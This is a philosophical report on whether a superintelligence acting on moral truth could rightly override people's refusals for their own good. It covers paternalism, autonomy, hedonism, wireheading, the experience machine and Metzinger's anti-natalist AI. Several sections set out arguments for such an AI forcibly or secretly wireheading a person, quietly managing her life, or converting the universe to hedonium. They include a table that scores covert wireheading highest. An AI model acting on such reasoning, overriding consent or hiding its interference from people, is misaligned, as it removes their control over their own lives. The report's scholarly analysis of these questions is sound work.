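# Wellbeing, paternalism and autonomy under a superintelligence that acts on moral truth

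## What it means for a superintelligence to act on moral truth for our good

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every cognitive domain. Much of the philosophical writing about such systems deals with the danger that one might pursue goals that are bad for people or unrelated to them. A different problem arises if the goals are good. Suppose the AI knew what was morally true, cared about it, and set out to make human lives go well. It might conclude that a woman would be better off with different desires, with less say over her own affairs, or attached to a device that kept her in constant pleasure. If she refused and the AI went ahead anyway, would it be treating her well?

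Doctors, parents and governments have long faced smaller versions of this problem. The answer depends partly on wellbeing, which is how well a life goes for the person living it, and partly on what anyone may do to someone else for that person's own good.

### Four assumptions

The problem only comes up if four things hold. First, moral truths exist, meaning that there are facts about what is good or right that don't depend on what anyone believes or wants. Second, the AI knows these facts. Third, it is motivated to act on them. Fourth, it has the power to do so, over human objections if necessary.

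It is reasonable, though contested, to assume that moral truths exist. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65 per cent of metaethicists (philosophers who study the status of moral claims) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that such truths exist, and about 26 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. If moral truths exist and careful reasoning can reach them, an AI that reasons better than any human should reach more of them. Most of the worry about superintelligence rests on the assumption that it would also be powerful in practice, though intelligence does not by definition bring power.

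An AI could come to be morally motivated in two ways. Engineers could give it the goal of doing what is right, or knowing what is right could itself motivate it. According to a strong form of moral internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something necessarily has some motivation to do it. If so, an AI that knew the moral truth would have some motivation to act on it. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, guesses that no law of nature makes every sufficiently intelligent creature moral, but he does not think the idea implausible enough to rule out. Many deny that moral knowledge would be enough to motivate an AI. Dung argues that a superintelligence could be better than anyone at saying what it ought to do and still not care. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends the orthogonality thesis, that more or less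 any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He thinks it could hold even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, because a highly intelligent agent might lack some faculty that full understanding requires. But the thesis is only about what is possible, so it allows for a superintelligence that cares about moral truth as well as one that cares only about paperclips. The rest of this report grants all four assumptions for the sake of argument.

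### Moral rightness and moral permissibility

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how one might build such an AI on purpose. Under the proposal he calls moral rightness, the designers give the AI the goal of doing whatever is morally right and leave it to work out what that is, instead of programming in a moral theory.

Bostrom compares this with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what humanity would wish if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Designers who choose moral rightness don't have to decide, as they would with CEV, how much agreement the extrapolated wishes need before the AI acts on them or how easily a majority may overrule a minority. Their AI would also behave well if humanity's extrapolated wishes turned out to be vicious, which Bostrom regards as a real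 possibility. Philosophers have never agreed on what "morally right" means, but he thinks an AI with a good command of ordinary language could make progress on that as its intelligence grew. The designers could tell it to fall back on CEV or shut itself down if there are no moral truths.

His deeper worry is that the AI might succeed, because doing what is right could be extremely harmful to us. Better engineering would not prevent this harm, since the AI would be doing exactly what its makers asked. Katja Grace (2015) writes in *Superintelligence 24*, a post for an online reading group on the book, that if moral realism is true, moral rightness is better than CEV, "though may be terrible for us".

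Bostrom tries to soften this with moral permissibility, under which the AI chooses, from the actions morality permits, one that humanity's CEV would prefer. How much this helps depends on what morality is like. If morality consists of a few basic constraints, a great many actions are permissible and our wishes can determine which one the AI takes. If the only permissible action is the one with the best consequences, our wishes make almost no difference, and the two proposals are nearly equivalent.

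Bostrom uses hedonistic consequentialism to illustrate how an AI that acts on moral truth could be bad for us. This theory holds that an action is right if and only if no feasible alternative would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. If it were true, an AI acting on it might convert the reachable universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to generate as much pleasure as possible. Human brains generate pleasure inefficiently, so we would probably all die. Bostrom would rather keep one galaxy, the Milky Way, for humans and their descendants and give the other hundred billion to hedonium. He thinks someone can prefer this and still place great weight on morality.

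Häggström doubts it, because the two plans treat the rest of the universe identically and differ only in the Milky Way. There the preserve might hold 10^24 thriving beings, whereas hedonium would support 10^45 happier ones. On the theory in question, choosing the preserve would be many orders of magnitude worse than every other wrong ever committed on Earth. He compares the appeal to fractions to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve.

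A commenter on Grace's post replied that moral uncertainty might remain even after the AI had thought for a long time, and that a finite gain might not count in an infinite universe. The first reply does not apply if the AI knows the moral truth. The second is too strong, because it would also make every finite good deed pointless. Häggström seems to be right that anyone who accepts the theory cannot use it to justify the preserve. That could be a reason to sacrifice the galaxy or a reason to doubt the theory.

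The people who die in the hedonium case, though, die for a larger total of pleasure that mostly goes to other beings, not for their own good. In the case of the woman and the pleasure device, the AI is trying to make her own life go as well as possible for her. Even so, what is best for her may differ from what she will accept. Moral permissibility protects her choice only if morality permits the AI to leave her with less than the best. Moral rightness might protect it just as well, because the moral truth could include a right to run one's own life, and then an AI that did what was right would never force pleasure on her. *Superintelligence 9*, an earlier post in the same reading group, similarly notes that whether an AI moved by morality would spare us depends on "what the moral truth really is".

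### Paternalism

Benefiting people without their agreement is paternalism. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), offers an analysis in three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing (or omitting) Z when

1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. Y has not consented;
3. X's only reason is a belief that Z will improve Y's wellbeing or otherwise serve Y's interests, values or good.

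Force, lying and withholding information all count as interference. A person who does not know what someone is doing to her has not consented to it, even if she has not refused. An AI that secretly rearranged a man's life for his benefit would therefore meet the second condition, just as one that locked him in would.

The first condition, that the act limits someone's liberty or autonomy, is harder to apply. In Dworkin's example, a wife hides her sleeping pills because her husband may be suicidal, and Dworkin leaves open whether she has limited his liberty or autonomy. A superintelligence could act almost entirely in this way, by changing which options are available to people, so the broader definition in *Internal and External Paternalism* fits the present question better. On that definition, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's decision-making for his own good and with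 indifference to his values.

The third condition marks the edge of the subject. Interference to protect other people is a different question.

Soft paternalism overrides only choices that are uninformed or not truly voluntary, while hard paternalism also overrides informed and voluntary ones. In John Stuart Mill's standard example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and a bystander cannot warn him because the bystander does not speak his language. Soft paternalism allows the bystander to hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, but requires letting him go if he knows and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist may sometimes stop him even then. *Paternalism* (Arneson 1998) defines the soft doctrine similarly, as the view that paternalism can be justified only when the person did not choose the action in a substantially voluntary way.

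A superintelligence would seldom need to hold anyone back for lack of a common language, because it could explain to anybody that a bridge was unsafe. The difficult cases are therefore those in which the person understands everything the AI can explain and still refuses. An AI that knew moral truth could also claim to correct people's values as well as their factual beliefs. Dworkin contrasts a man who jumps from a window because he thinks he will float to the ground with a man who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. A human paternalist can often claim to know better than the first man, but an AI that knew what was good for people could claim to know better than the second as well.

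### Four senses of autonomy

Dworkin's first condition mentions autonomy, or self-government. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998) distinguishes four things philosophers mean by the word: a capacity, an actual condition, a personal ideal and a right. Three of these matter in what follows.

Autonomy as a capacity is the ability to govern oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a basic form of this capacity, which most adults have and young children lack, and which is a barrier to unchecked paternalism. Autonomy as a condition is what a person achieves when she uses the capacity effectively and so runs her own life. Autonomy as a right is a claim that others not take control of her life away from her. Perceived autonomy, which psychologists study, is the feeling that one's actions are one's own.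 Here it replaces the personal ideal as the fourth sense.

A person can have autonomy in one of these senses and lack it in another. A prisoner may be fully capable of running her life but have little chance to do so. A man whose father secretly bribes every employer who hires him may feel entirely self-made. His capacity is intact and his perceived autonomy is high, but he has less of the achieved condition than he thinks, and on many views his father has violated his right to autonomy. So the fact that people feel free doesn't show that they are free, and this distinction would matter a great deal with an AI that could produce the feeling directly.

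### Three test cases

The same three cases come up in nearly every part of the discussion.

**Wireheading** means producing pleasure by stimulating the brain directly, so that a person feels wonderful even though nothing good has happened to her. If an AI's only goal were to increase her pleasure, this might be the most efficient way to do it.

**The experience machine** is a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The user floats in a tank while the machine gives her whatever experiences she likes. It seems to her that she is writing a novel or raising a family, but neither the novel nor the family exists. Unlike the wireheaded person, she has a full mental life.

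**The managed life** takes place in the real world, with a real job and a real marriage, but a benevolent overseer has arranged the person's important options and outcomes. The overseer made a job open up when it did, for example, and made sure she was never offered a ruinous investment. Her beliefs about her surroundings can all be true, except her belief about who has been directing her life.

A critic who thinks a good life needs contact with reality can object to the tank and the electrode. That objection has little force against the managed life, where the friends and the work are real, so the critic will need another reason to reject it, probably one about who is in charge. This makes the managed life the hardest of the three to reject. It is probably also the one a superintelligence would be most likely to choose if it had learned that there is more to wellbeing than pleasure.

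In each case the person has understood the offer and refused it. If the AI proceeds anyway, that is hard paternalism. It might instead change her desires first so that she accepts. Whether that would benefit her is a separate question.

### The argument for interfering

The case in favour of going ahead is short:

1. The AI ought to make each person's life go as well as possible.
2. Wellbeing can be raised by means the person rejects.
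3. The AI can find and apply those means.
4. No objection to interfering outweighs the gain.

So the AI should interfere.

The first three premises give the AI a reason to act, and premise 4 makes that reason decisive. People who find paternalism obviously sensible tend to leave premise 4 out. Arneson reports the argument for paternalism in that form, as the claim that where it is possible to stop someone from hurting himself, nothing counts against stopping him. Dworkin finds it very implausible that a benefit to the person settles the matter by itself, because any sensible view has to distinguish a good that people ask for from one "thrust upon them against their will". Arneson also records two common replies to the paternalist. The first is that a policy of permitting paternalism does more harm than good in the long run. The second is that paternalism violates a right of autonomy even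 when the results are good. Premise 3 removes much of the force of the first reply, since this paternalist knows what it is doing, but it does not answer the second.

The sections on pleasure, the experience machine, desire, and autonomy as a part of wellbeing cover Premise 2. The premise looks safe if wellbeing is pleasure, since an electrode can produce pleasure whether or not anyone approves of it. It is harder to defend if being respected as an independent agent is itself part of wellbeing, because the interference then destroys some of the good it was meant to deliver.

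Premise 3 may be false even for a superintelligence. It seems to require only competence, but some goods may disappear when someone else supplies them, however skilled the supplier. The sections on achievement and too much help, the psychological evidence, and changing people's desires discuss this possibility.

Premise 4 is the subject of the sections on the objections to paternalism, on whether superior minds could treat adults as wards (people whose decisions a guardian legitimately makes), and on managed lives. Premise 1 is the last to be questioned, in the section on consent, refusal and exit, where the issue is whether a duty to benefit someone still holds if she says no.

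## Pleasure as the whole of wellbeing, and wireheading

Hedonism, the view that a person's wellbeing consists only in their pleasure minus their pain, gives an AI the simplest case for overriding a refusal. The textbook *The Philosophy of Well-Being* divides hedonism into three claims: all and only pleasure is good for us in itself, all and only pain is bad for us in itself, and how well off a person is depends only on the balance of the two that she experiences. Money, health and friends benefit people only so far as they bring pleasure or prevent pain. Few would deny that pleasure is one good among several. Hedonism is distinctive, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because it makes pleasure and pain the only things of ultimate importance.

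As a formula, lifetime wellbeing is W = Σ [p(t) − d(t)], where p(t) is the pleasure a person feels at moment t, d(t) is the pain, and the sum runs over every moment of her life. Pleasure here includes contentment, and pain includes boredom and grief.

The usual argument for hedonism is that agony is bad because of how it feels, and that something a person never experiences can hardly affect her wellbeing (Happier Lives Institute, *The philosophy of wellbeing*, 2020). *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom, 2022) gives a reason to be a little wary of this argument. It compares the conscious self to a village elder who keeps his authority only while the villagers trust him, and who feels their pressure as reward and punishment. Such a self would learn to give weight to pleasure and suffering even if other things mattered too.

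### What a refusal costs

Suppose the woman who refuses the pleasure device has forty years left and would average +3 over them, which is mildly happy. The AI can keep her at +9.

| What the AI does | Calculation | Remaining wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 40 × 3 | 120 |
| Wireheads her by force | 40 × 9 − 50 for her distress | 310 |
| Wireheads her in her sleep, without warning | 40 × 9 | 360 |

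Under hedonism, her refusal matters only because of the distress she feels when the AI ignores it. That distress would have to exceed 240 units, equal to the pleasure in eighty years of her ordinary life, before forcing her would leave her worse off. If she never finds out, ignoring her refusal makes no difference to her wellbeing. She could even die much sooner and still be better off, since nineteen years at +9 minus the fifty units of distress come to 121.

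The example assumes that all pleasure can be measured on one scale and that units felt at different times can be added together. Both assumptions are doubtful, but the verdict requires only a short period of distress and a long period of much greater pleasure, not exact figures.

### What kind of pleasure

The calculation also assumes that we know what pleasure is. It might be a feeling that we get both from drinking lemonade and from listening to an opera. For the philosopher Fred Feldman, the pleasure that matters is the attitude of being pleased about something. A mother can be pleased that her daughter passed an exam without having any special sensation. On his account, a sensation is a sensory pleasure if the person is pleased to be having it.

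Crisp and Kringelbach (2017), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited*, similarly distinguish accounts on which pleasure is a felt quality from accounts on which it is any experience the person has a favourable attitude towards, such as wanting it to continue. They prefer the first kind, because people often explain why they want an experience to continue by saying that it is pleasurable, and that would explain nothing if the wanting were what made it pleasurable. Neither kind of account gives the woman a veto, though, because what matters is what she feels or favours once the current is on.

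John Stuart Mill thought that adding up amounts of pleasure leaves out differences in quality. He held that the pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral sentiments are better in kind than those of the body, and that people who know both should judge. If they would not give up one pleasure for any quantity of another, the first is superior in quality. On this view, if an electrode supplies only bodily pleasure, no number of years of stimulation could make up for losing a life of friendship and music.

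Crisp and Kringelbach conclude from neuroscience that the brain adds the same pleasure to very different experiences. If there were two kinds of pleasantness, one would expect two quite different brain states underneath them, but imaging studies find strikingly similar activity for food, sex, drugs, friends and art. They add that evolution tends to reuse old circuits, and that a common currency would make it easier to choose between, say, listening to opera and finding food. A more recent paper, *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors*, also reports that musical pleasure engages the circuitry that serves primary rewards. Similar brain activity doesn't prove that the pleasure is the same, and Crisp and Kringelbach leave open whether thought and pleasure together produce an experience that is more than the sum of its parts.

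Even if Mill is right that some kinds of pleasure are better than others, that only changes which pleasures the AI should supply. It would have a reason to replace the electrode with something that gave her the pleasures of opera and mathematics, and it would still not need her permission.

### Rats, patients and craving

The idea of wireheading comes from real experiments. In the 1950s, the psychologist James Olds was sending pulses of current into a rat's brain when he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last one (National Academy of Sciences, *Biographical Memoirs*, 1999). Olds and Milner followed this up in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). Their rats pressed a lever continually just to receive a pulse to a small region in the middle of the brain, and the effect was comparable to that of natural rewards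 (NeuWrite West, *Olds & Milner, 1954*). Olds took the pressing to mean that the stimulation was pleasurable.

The psychiatrist Robert Heath of Tulane University began putting electrodes into human patients in the same decade. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* describes his programme for institutionalised patients with epilepsy, schizophrenia and depression, whom he hoped to cure by stimulating the right brain regions. The BBC's *The science of addiction* describes a later patient, known only as B-19, whom the military had expelled for homosexual tendencies. In 1970 Heath gave him a button that controlled the current, partly to try to "cure" him of being gay. B-19 pressed it more than 1,000 times a session. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge says that the stimulation made him intensely aroused, and B-19 felt a compulsion to masturbate. That sounds more like an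 urge than enjoyment, and the abusive setting makes it hard to say what his behaviour proves.

Berridge's own research separates "wanting", the drive to get something, from "liking", the enjoyment of it. They usually go together, but wanting can rise on its own. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating* uses the distinction to explain why people eat more of a tempting food without enjoying it more. To measure liking in animals, researchers drip sugar solution into the mouth and record movements such as rhythmic tongue protrusions. According to *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction*, a review of this research, later studies suggest that behaviour like the rats' lever-pressing reflects wanting and not necessarily liking.

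If so, old-fashioned wireheading fails by the hedonist's own standard. A woman who presses a button a thousand times because she can't stop might be at +1, or below zero if the craving itself is unpleasant. This depends on pleasure being a felt quality. If pleasure were any experience one wants to continue, B-19's frantic pressing would come close to showing that he felt great pleasure. That seems a good reason to side with Crisp and Kringelbach.

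### Electrodes in the right place

None of this protects the woman from a superintelligence, because the experiments on rats and patients show only that early experimenters may have stimulated the wrong places. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) attributes wanting to a large, widely distributed system and liking to a smaller set of "hedonic hotspots". *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* lists several, including small parts of the nucleus accumbens, the ventral pallidum and the orbitofrontal cortex, where local drug injections or other manipulations strengthen an animal's liking reactions to sweetness. Related evidence in people comes from *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism* (Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger, 2018), which found that naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, reduced volunteers' pleasure in looking at erotic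 pictures. It also lowered their brain activity when the reward arrived, but not while they were anticipating it.

Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* describes the hotspots as adding a "pleasure gloss" to sensations that are neutral in themselves. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, use this idea to imagine an AI that maximises human pleasure. It could add the strongest possible gloss to everything we sense, or rebuild our brains so that one easily arranged experience, such as lying still on the ground, gave us the most pleasure possible.

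Much of the hotspot research measures how much better sugar tastes to a rat, which doesn't show that a human brain could stay at +9 for forty years. Wanting and liking may also be hard to separate, since *Disentangling the role of NAc D1 and D2 cells in hedonic eating* found that one type of cell in the nucleus accumbens promotes both. These would be serious obstacles for a surgeon, but a premise of the argument for interfering is that the AI can find and apply the means.

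Bostrom's best-known example of the danger is very similar. According to a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he imagines programmers who give an AI the goal "make us happy". The AI puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of our brains and keeps us on a permanent "bliss loop". Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, which means achieving a goal in a way its designers never intended. The AI may well understand that they meant something else, but its goal is to make them happy, not to do what they meant. Bostrom explains that part of the trouble is that a programmer would have to define happiness in terms that ultimately reduce to those of the AI's programming language.

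An AI that acts on moral truth avoids this problem because it isn't following a badly worded instruction. If hedonism is true, the bliss loop is not a misreading, and the designers were wrong about what would be good for them. Someone who still thinks the AI has harmed its patients has to reject hedonism. Muehlhauser and Helm do, since they take our dislike of such worlds to suggest that we value more than pleasure. But what people value could differ from what is good for them, and there is a similar dispute about intuitions against the experience machine.

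### Three defences of leaving people alone

Hedonists have often wanted to protect people's choices, mainly on the ground that autonomy, in the sense of actually running one's own life, is a good means to pleasure. Bostrom argues in a 2022 draft that a society that values personal freedom will do fairly well hedonically even if nobody mentions pleasure, because free people steer away from what makes them miserable. This argument is strong against ordinary governments, which know less about people's pleasures than the people themselves do, but it fails against an AI that knows more. The remaining hedonistic reasons against overruling people are the distress it causes them and the fear it spreads to others who wonder whether they are next. Those harms could be large, but the AI could reduce them by acting secretly or by wireheading everybody at once.

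Hedonists can also point out that people who chase pleasure often fail to get it. Henry Sidgwick called this the paradox of hedonism, and Mill reported that he became happy only by aiming at something else. Sidgwick thought that people can still seek pleasure successfully, but only if they put the goal partly out of sight. This is a problem for people seeking their own pleasure. When the AI seeks pleasure for the woman, she needn't think about it at all, so the paradox is if anything a reason to let the AI do it. The paradox might favour a managed life over an electrode if she gets more pleasure from being absorbed in her work, but then it would also give the AI a reason to hide its part in arranging that work.

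Feldman's truth-adjusted pleasure goes further by changing the theory. A pleasure counts for more if the person is pleased about something true, and for less if they are pleased about something false. If false pleasures count for a tenth of their usual value, forty years at +9 in the experience machine, spent being pleased about a novel she never wrote, would be worth 36 units, compared with the 120 she would have had outside.

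Discounting pleasures taken in falsehoods doesn't rule out the electrode, because the wireheaded woman is pleased about how she feels, and she really does feel that way. The managed life also keeps most of its value, since the job and the marriage are real, and only her pleasure in having got there by herself rests on a mistake. Feldman also considered adjusting pleasures by whether their objects deserve them, which might rule out the electrode. Either change gives up much of what made hedonism attractive, since two lives could feel exactly alike and one would still be better for the person living it because of a fact she never experiences. That is close to saying that knowledge is good for people in itself, which is an objective-list theory.

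### Engineered bliss

The philosopher David Pearce has long argued that we should use biotechnology to abolish suffering. His posts in HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014) favour "gradients" of bliss over a constant maximum. People would still have better and worse days, but within a range shifted upwards, perhaps radically. If the woman's days now run from +1 to +5, the AI could add six to each. Her average would be +9, the same as on the electrode, and she would keep her work, her friends and her sense that some things are better than others. She might also agree to it, which would avoid the fifty units of distress. So even a purely hedonistic AI would have reason to offer this before using force.

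It would stop being the best option as soon as a uniform maximum produced more pleasure. Pearce accepts this, and says that a superintelligence might convert us into "orgasmium", which is much the same as hedonium. He thinks this looks inescapable if one applies classical utilitarianism on a cosmic scale. He adds that someone who did not want to be converted might reasonably regard AI researchers who hold that theory as a severe existential risk.

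Pearce still expects a superintelligence to be benevolent. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, he argues that a mind able to represent everyone's experience fully would feel their pain as its own. He compares it to people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel the touch they see on someone else. He says such a mind might turn you into a "blissful smart angel", but could not wantonly hurt you. A commenter, G Gordon Worley III, objected that humans feel empathy because they model other people with the machinery they use for themselves, and that an AI may not be built that way.

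Even if Pearce is right, an AI could empathize with the woman without deferring to her. If it felt her fear as its own, it would have 50 units of reason to hold back and 240 to go ahead.

### When the balance is negative

The calculation changes if most lives have negative wellbeing. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that we recognise as better than us at moral reasoning and that respects the values we gave it. It discovers that sentient creatures suffer far more than they can notice, and that biological creatures almost never reach even a neutral balance of joy and suffering. It also finds that suffering is more urgent than joy, and that our own values, made consistent, put reducing suffering first. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future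 self-conscious beings. In this scenario, humans can't see this because evolution has given them an "existence bias".

Metzinger offers this as a thought experiment, not a prediction. Anti-natalism assigns a negative value to coming into existence, so his AI would want people to stop having children but would not want to kill anyone. Muehlhauser and Helm describe a harsher case, in which an AI that aims to minimise human suffering kills everybody painlessly.

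Metzinger admits that his claim about the balance of suffering may be false, or that we could make it false. The superintelligence might alter our brains so that our lives went well, which he calls "Scenario 2". If the AI is as powerful as this report assumes, that possibility seems to defeat the argument against human existence. An AI that can raise a life from −1 to +9 has no hedonistic reason to prefer nonexistence, which scores zero. Metzinger replies that wild animals would go on suffering, but that isn't a reason for humans not to exist, and it may be a reason for humans to stay and help the animals.

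To reach Metzinger's conclusion anyway, the AI would have to give suffering absolute priority over happiness. He leaves open whether the priority is absolute or relative. If it is relative and pain counts double, a life with 360 units of pleasure and 20 of pain is still worth 320. If it is absolute, a single headache is enough to make a wonderful life not worth starting, which is very hard to believe. The intuition he appeals to, that it is more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a happy person happier, supports only the relative version.

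The fact that nobody suffers from not existing doesn't show that not existing is in anyone's interest, because a person who never exists isn't spared anything either. For someone already alive, a hedonist should count death as a loss of the pleasure she would have had, which is 120 units in the woman's case. The appeal to existence bias is also weak, because Metzinger distrusts our will to live as a product of natural selection but relies on the urgency of pain, which natural selection also produced.

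Metzinger also denies that there are moral facts, so his AI only tries to make our intuitions consistent. Lukas Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, objects that there are many ways of doing this, so the result would depend on judgement calls by the AI's creators. An AI that inferred our values from our choices, for example, would never conclude that we were biased towards existing. This objection works well against Metzinger's AI but less well against one that knows the moral truth, because that AI's conclusions would not depend on its creators' choices.

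Gloor also objects that the scenario considers only experience and leaves out people's life goals. This objection applies whether or not there are moral truths, but a hedonist will reply that goals matter only because of how it feels to pursue and achieve them. Gloor prefers a future in which technology abolishes suffering and people go on existing, partly because people with very different values could support it.

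## The experience machine and what refusing it shows

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) uses an imaginary machine to test the hedonist's claim that goals matter only because of how they feel. You pick two years of experiences from a large library, come out for ten minutes or ten hours, and pick the next two years. Inside, you believe everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life, and expects you to refuse.

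Nozick gives three reasons for refusing. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks that someone who has floated in a tank for years is "an indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly, neither kind nor cruel. And the machine confines its users to a reality that people have made, with no contact with anything deeper. The claim about character seems the weakest. A woman who stands her ground against a simulated attacker she believes is real is arguably showing courage.

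Nozick then asks whether better machines could supply what this one lacks. A transformation machine would turn the woman into whatever sort of person she wanted to be, as long as she remained herself. He thinks nobody would use it and then climb into the tank, so people must want more than good experiences and a good character. A result machine would produce in the world any result that she would have produced. What disturbs him most about these machines is "their living of our lives for us". An AI that rewrote her character would be much like the transformation machine, and one that quietly arranged her successes would be much like the result machine, so his complaint also applies to the managed life outside the tank.

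In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick's choice is now for a whole life, friendly beings from another galaxy run the machines, and the user forgets having entered. He also argues, using a case without a machine, that we would not wish for our children a life full of satisfactions that all depended on deceptions they never detected, with critics who snicker behind their backs and a spouse who has secret affairs. A man in that position takes pride in his art because he thinks people admire it, and he wants their admiration, not merely the feeling of being admired.

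Nozick concludes that a connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. He would find the machine less objectionable if everyone shared the same illusion, but would still object. He doesn't claim that reality outweighs everything else. He sets aside comparisons with a life of torture, allows that some time in the machine might do someone good, and grants that happiness may be the most important good.

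### From refusing to a theory of wellbeing

Philosophers have turned the case into an argument against hedonism:

1. Most people would refuse to enter the machine for life.
2. They do not refuse because they misunderstand the case or because of an irrelevant bias.
3. In refusing, they are judging what would be good for them, not what they owe to others.
4. The best explanation of this judgement is that something besides experience contributes to wellbeing.

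So hedonism is false, and so is any other theory on which only mental states make a life better or worse for the person living it.

The argument is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* notes, most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that everyone should. A critic can therefore attack the argument by offering another explanation of the refusals that is at least as good.

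### How many people refuse

Nozick did not survey anyone about his 1974 scenario. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave it to 79 first-year students from marketing and philosophy classes, and 66 of them (84 per cent) preferred reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) used a shorter version, and 71 per cent of their participants refused.

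The majority was smaller in Weijers's *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). He asked 140 Americans, recruited online, to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine in 2062. Life inside would be "vastly more enjoyable and varied" and free of illness. He told them to ignore the effects on family and society and say what would be best for themselves, and 42 per cent said they should accept. People who were interested in virtual reality or had recently felt depressed were more likely to accept, but Weijers had tested many variables and had not yet corrected for that.

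Kelly Inglis (2021) asked a different question at a Chinese university. In her scenario, every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives pure pleasure, like a constant heroin high, without simulating a world. Only 5.3 per cent of participants thought this was a good future to aim for, which suggests that people outside the West dislike wireheading too. But she asked what would make a good future for the world, so participants may have been making a moral judgement rather than judging anyone's wellbeing.

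It seems that most people would refuse the experience machine, but the majority ranges from 58 to 84 per cent depending on the wording and the sample. An AI that assumed everyone would refuse would be wrong about a large minority.

### Misunderstandings of the case

Some people refuse the machine for reasons that Nozick ruled out. A third of the refusers in Weijers's student survey worried about things like the machine breaking down. Weijers thought another tenth had overreacted, for example by calling the machine scary or unnatural. This second count is questionable, because one of Nozick's objections is that the machine is artificial. But even if we exclude both groups and assume they don't overlap, about 37 refusers remain, compared with 13 students who would plug in.

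Philosophers followed the instructions no better than laypeople in a study by Guido Löhr (2018). Of the philosophers who chose reality, 46 per cent had misread the scenario in one of these ways, compared with 39 per cent of laypeople. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent across different versions of the case.

Hindriks and Douven tried to make the offer less strange by replacing the machine with a pill. The share who accepted rose from 29 per cent for the machine to 53 per cent for a pill that gave pleasant experiences, and 89 per cent would take a pill that improved their overall functioning. People may dislike tanks and electrodes more than they dislike artificial pleasure. But someone who takes the pleasure pill still lives in the real world with her friends, and only her feelings change. The results would therefore also fit if people welcomed extra pleasure as long as they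 kept in touch with reality.

Another worry is that the machine might kill its user. It has to make her forget that she entered, and it may have to change her beliefs about herself so that suddenly being a great novelist seems natural to her. Ben Bramble (2016) and Christopher Belshaw (2014) suggest that she might not survive these changes as the same person. If so, a hedonist can agree that she should refuse to enter. Nozick's question assumes that she survives, so this is not a good objection to his argument. But an AI that built such a machine could not simply assume that she would survive.

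### Status quo bias

Perhaps people refuse the experience machine because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes experiments in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. They could swap it for the other at no cost, but only about 10 per cent did. In a study of electricity customers, about 60 per cent of those with reliable, expensive service preferred to keep it, as did about 60 per cent of those with cheap, unreliable service. Only 6 per cent of each group wanted the other group's service.

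In 2010, Felipe De Brigard tested for this bias by making the machine the status quo. He gave 72 undergraduates one of three versions of a scenario, with 24 students for each. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life has been a computer program because of a mistake, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. Of the students who were told nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent wanted to leave the machine. So did 13 per cent of those told they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and 50 per cent of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. In a further version, the man added that life outside was not at all like the life they knew, and 59 per cent chose to stay. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is virtual.

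The 13 per cent figure is sometimes quoted alone, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, as if it were the share of people who would leave the machine for reality. It comes from the prison version, in which even someone who rejects hedonism might well stay. The 54 per cent figure is more informative, and it is hard to explain by bias alone. If people only preferred what was familiar, nearly all of them should have stayed, just as nearly all the students kept their mugs. But about half would give up everything they knew for a reality they had heard nothing about. I would expect that only if many people cared about reality, though with 24 students the true figure could be anywhere from about a third to nearly three quarters.

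Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, makes the related objection that De Brigard reversed the bias instead of removing it. Weijers tried to remove it. He asked his students to advise a stranger, Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine without noticing the switches. Boris had nearly all his best experiences in the machine, and he must now choose permanently between the machine and reality. About 55 per cent of the students said the machine was the better choice for him, compared with the 16 per cent who would plug in themselves under Nozick's wording.

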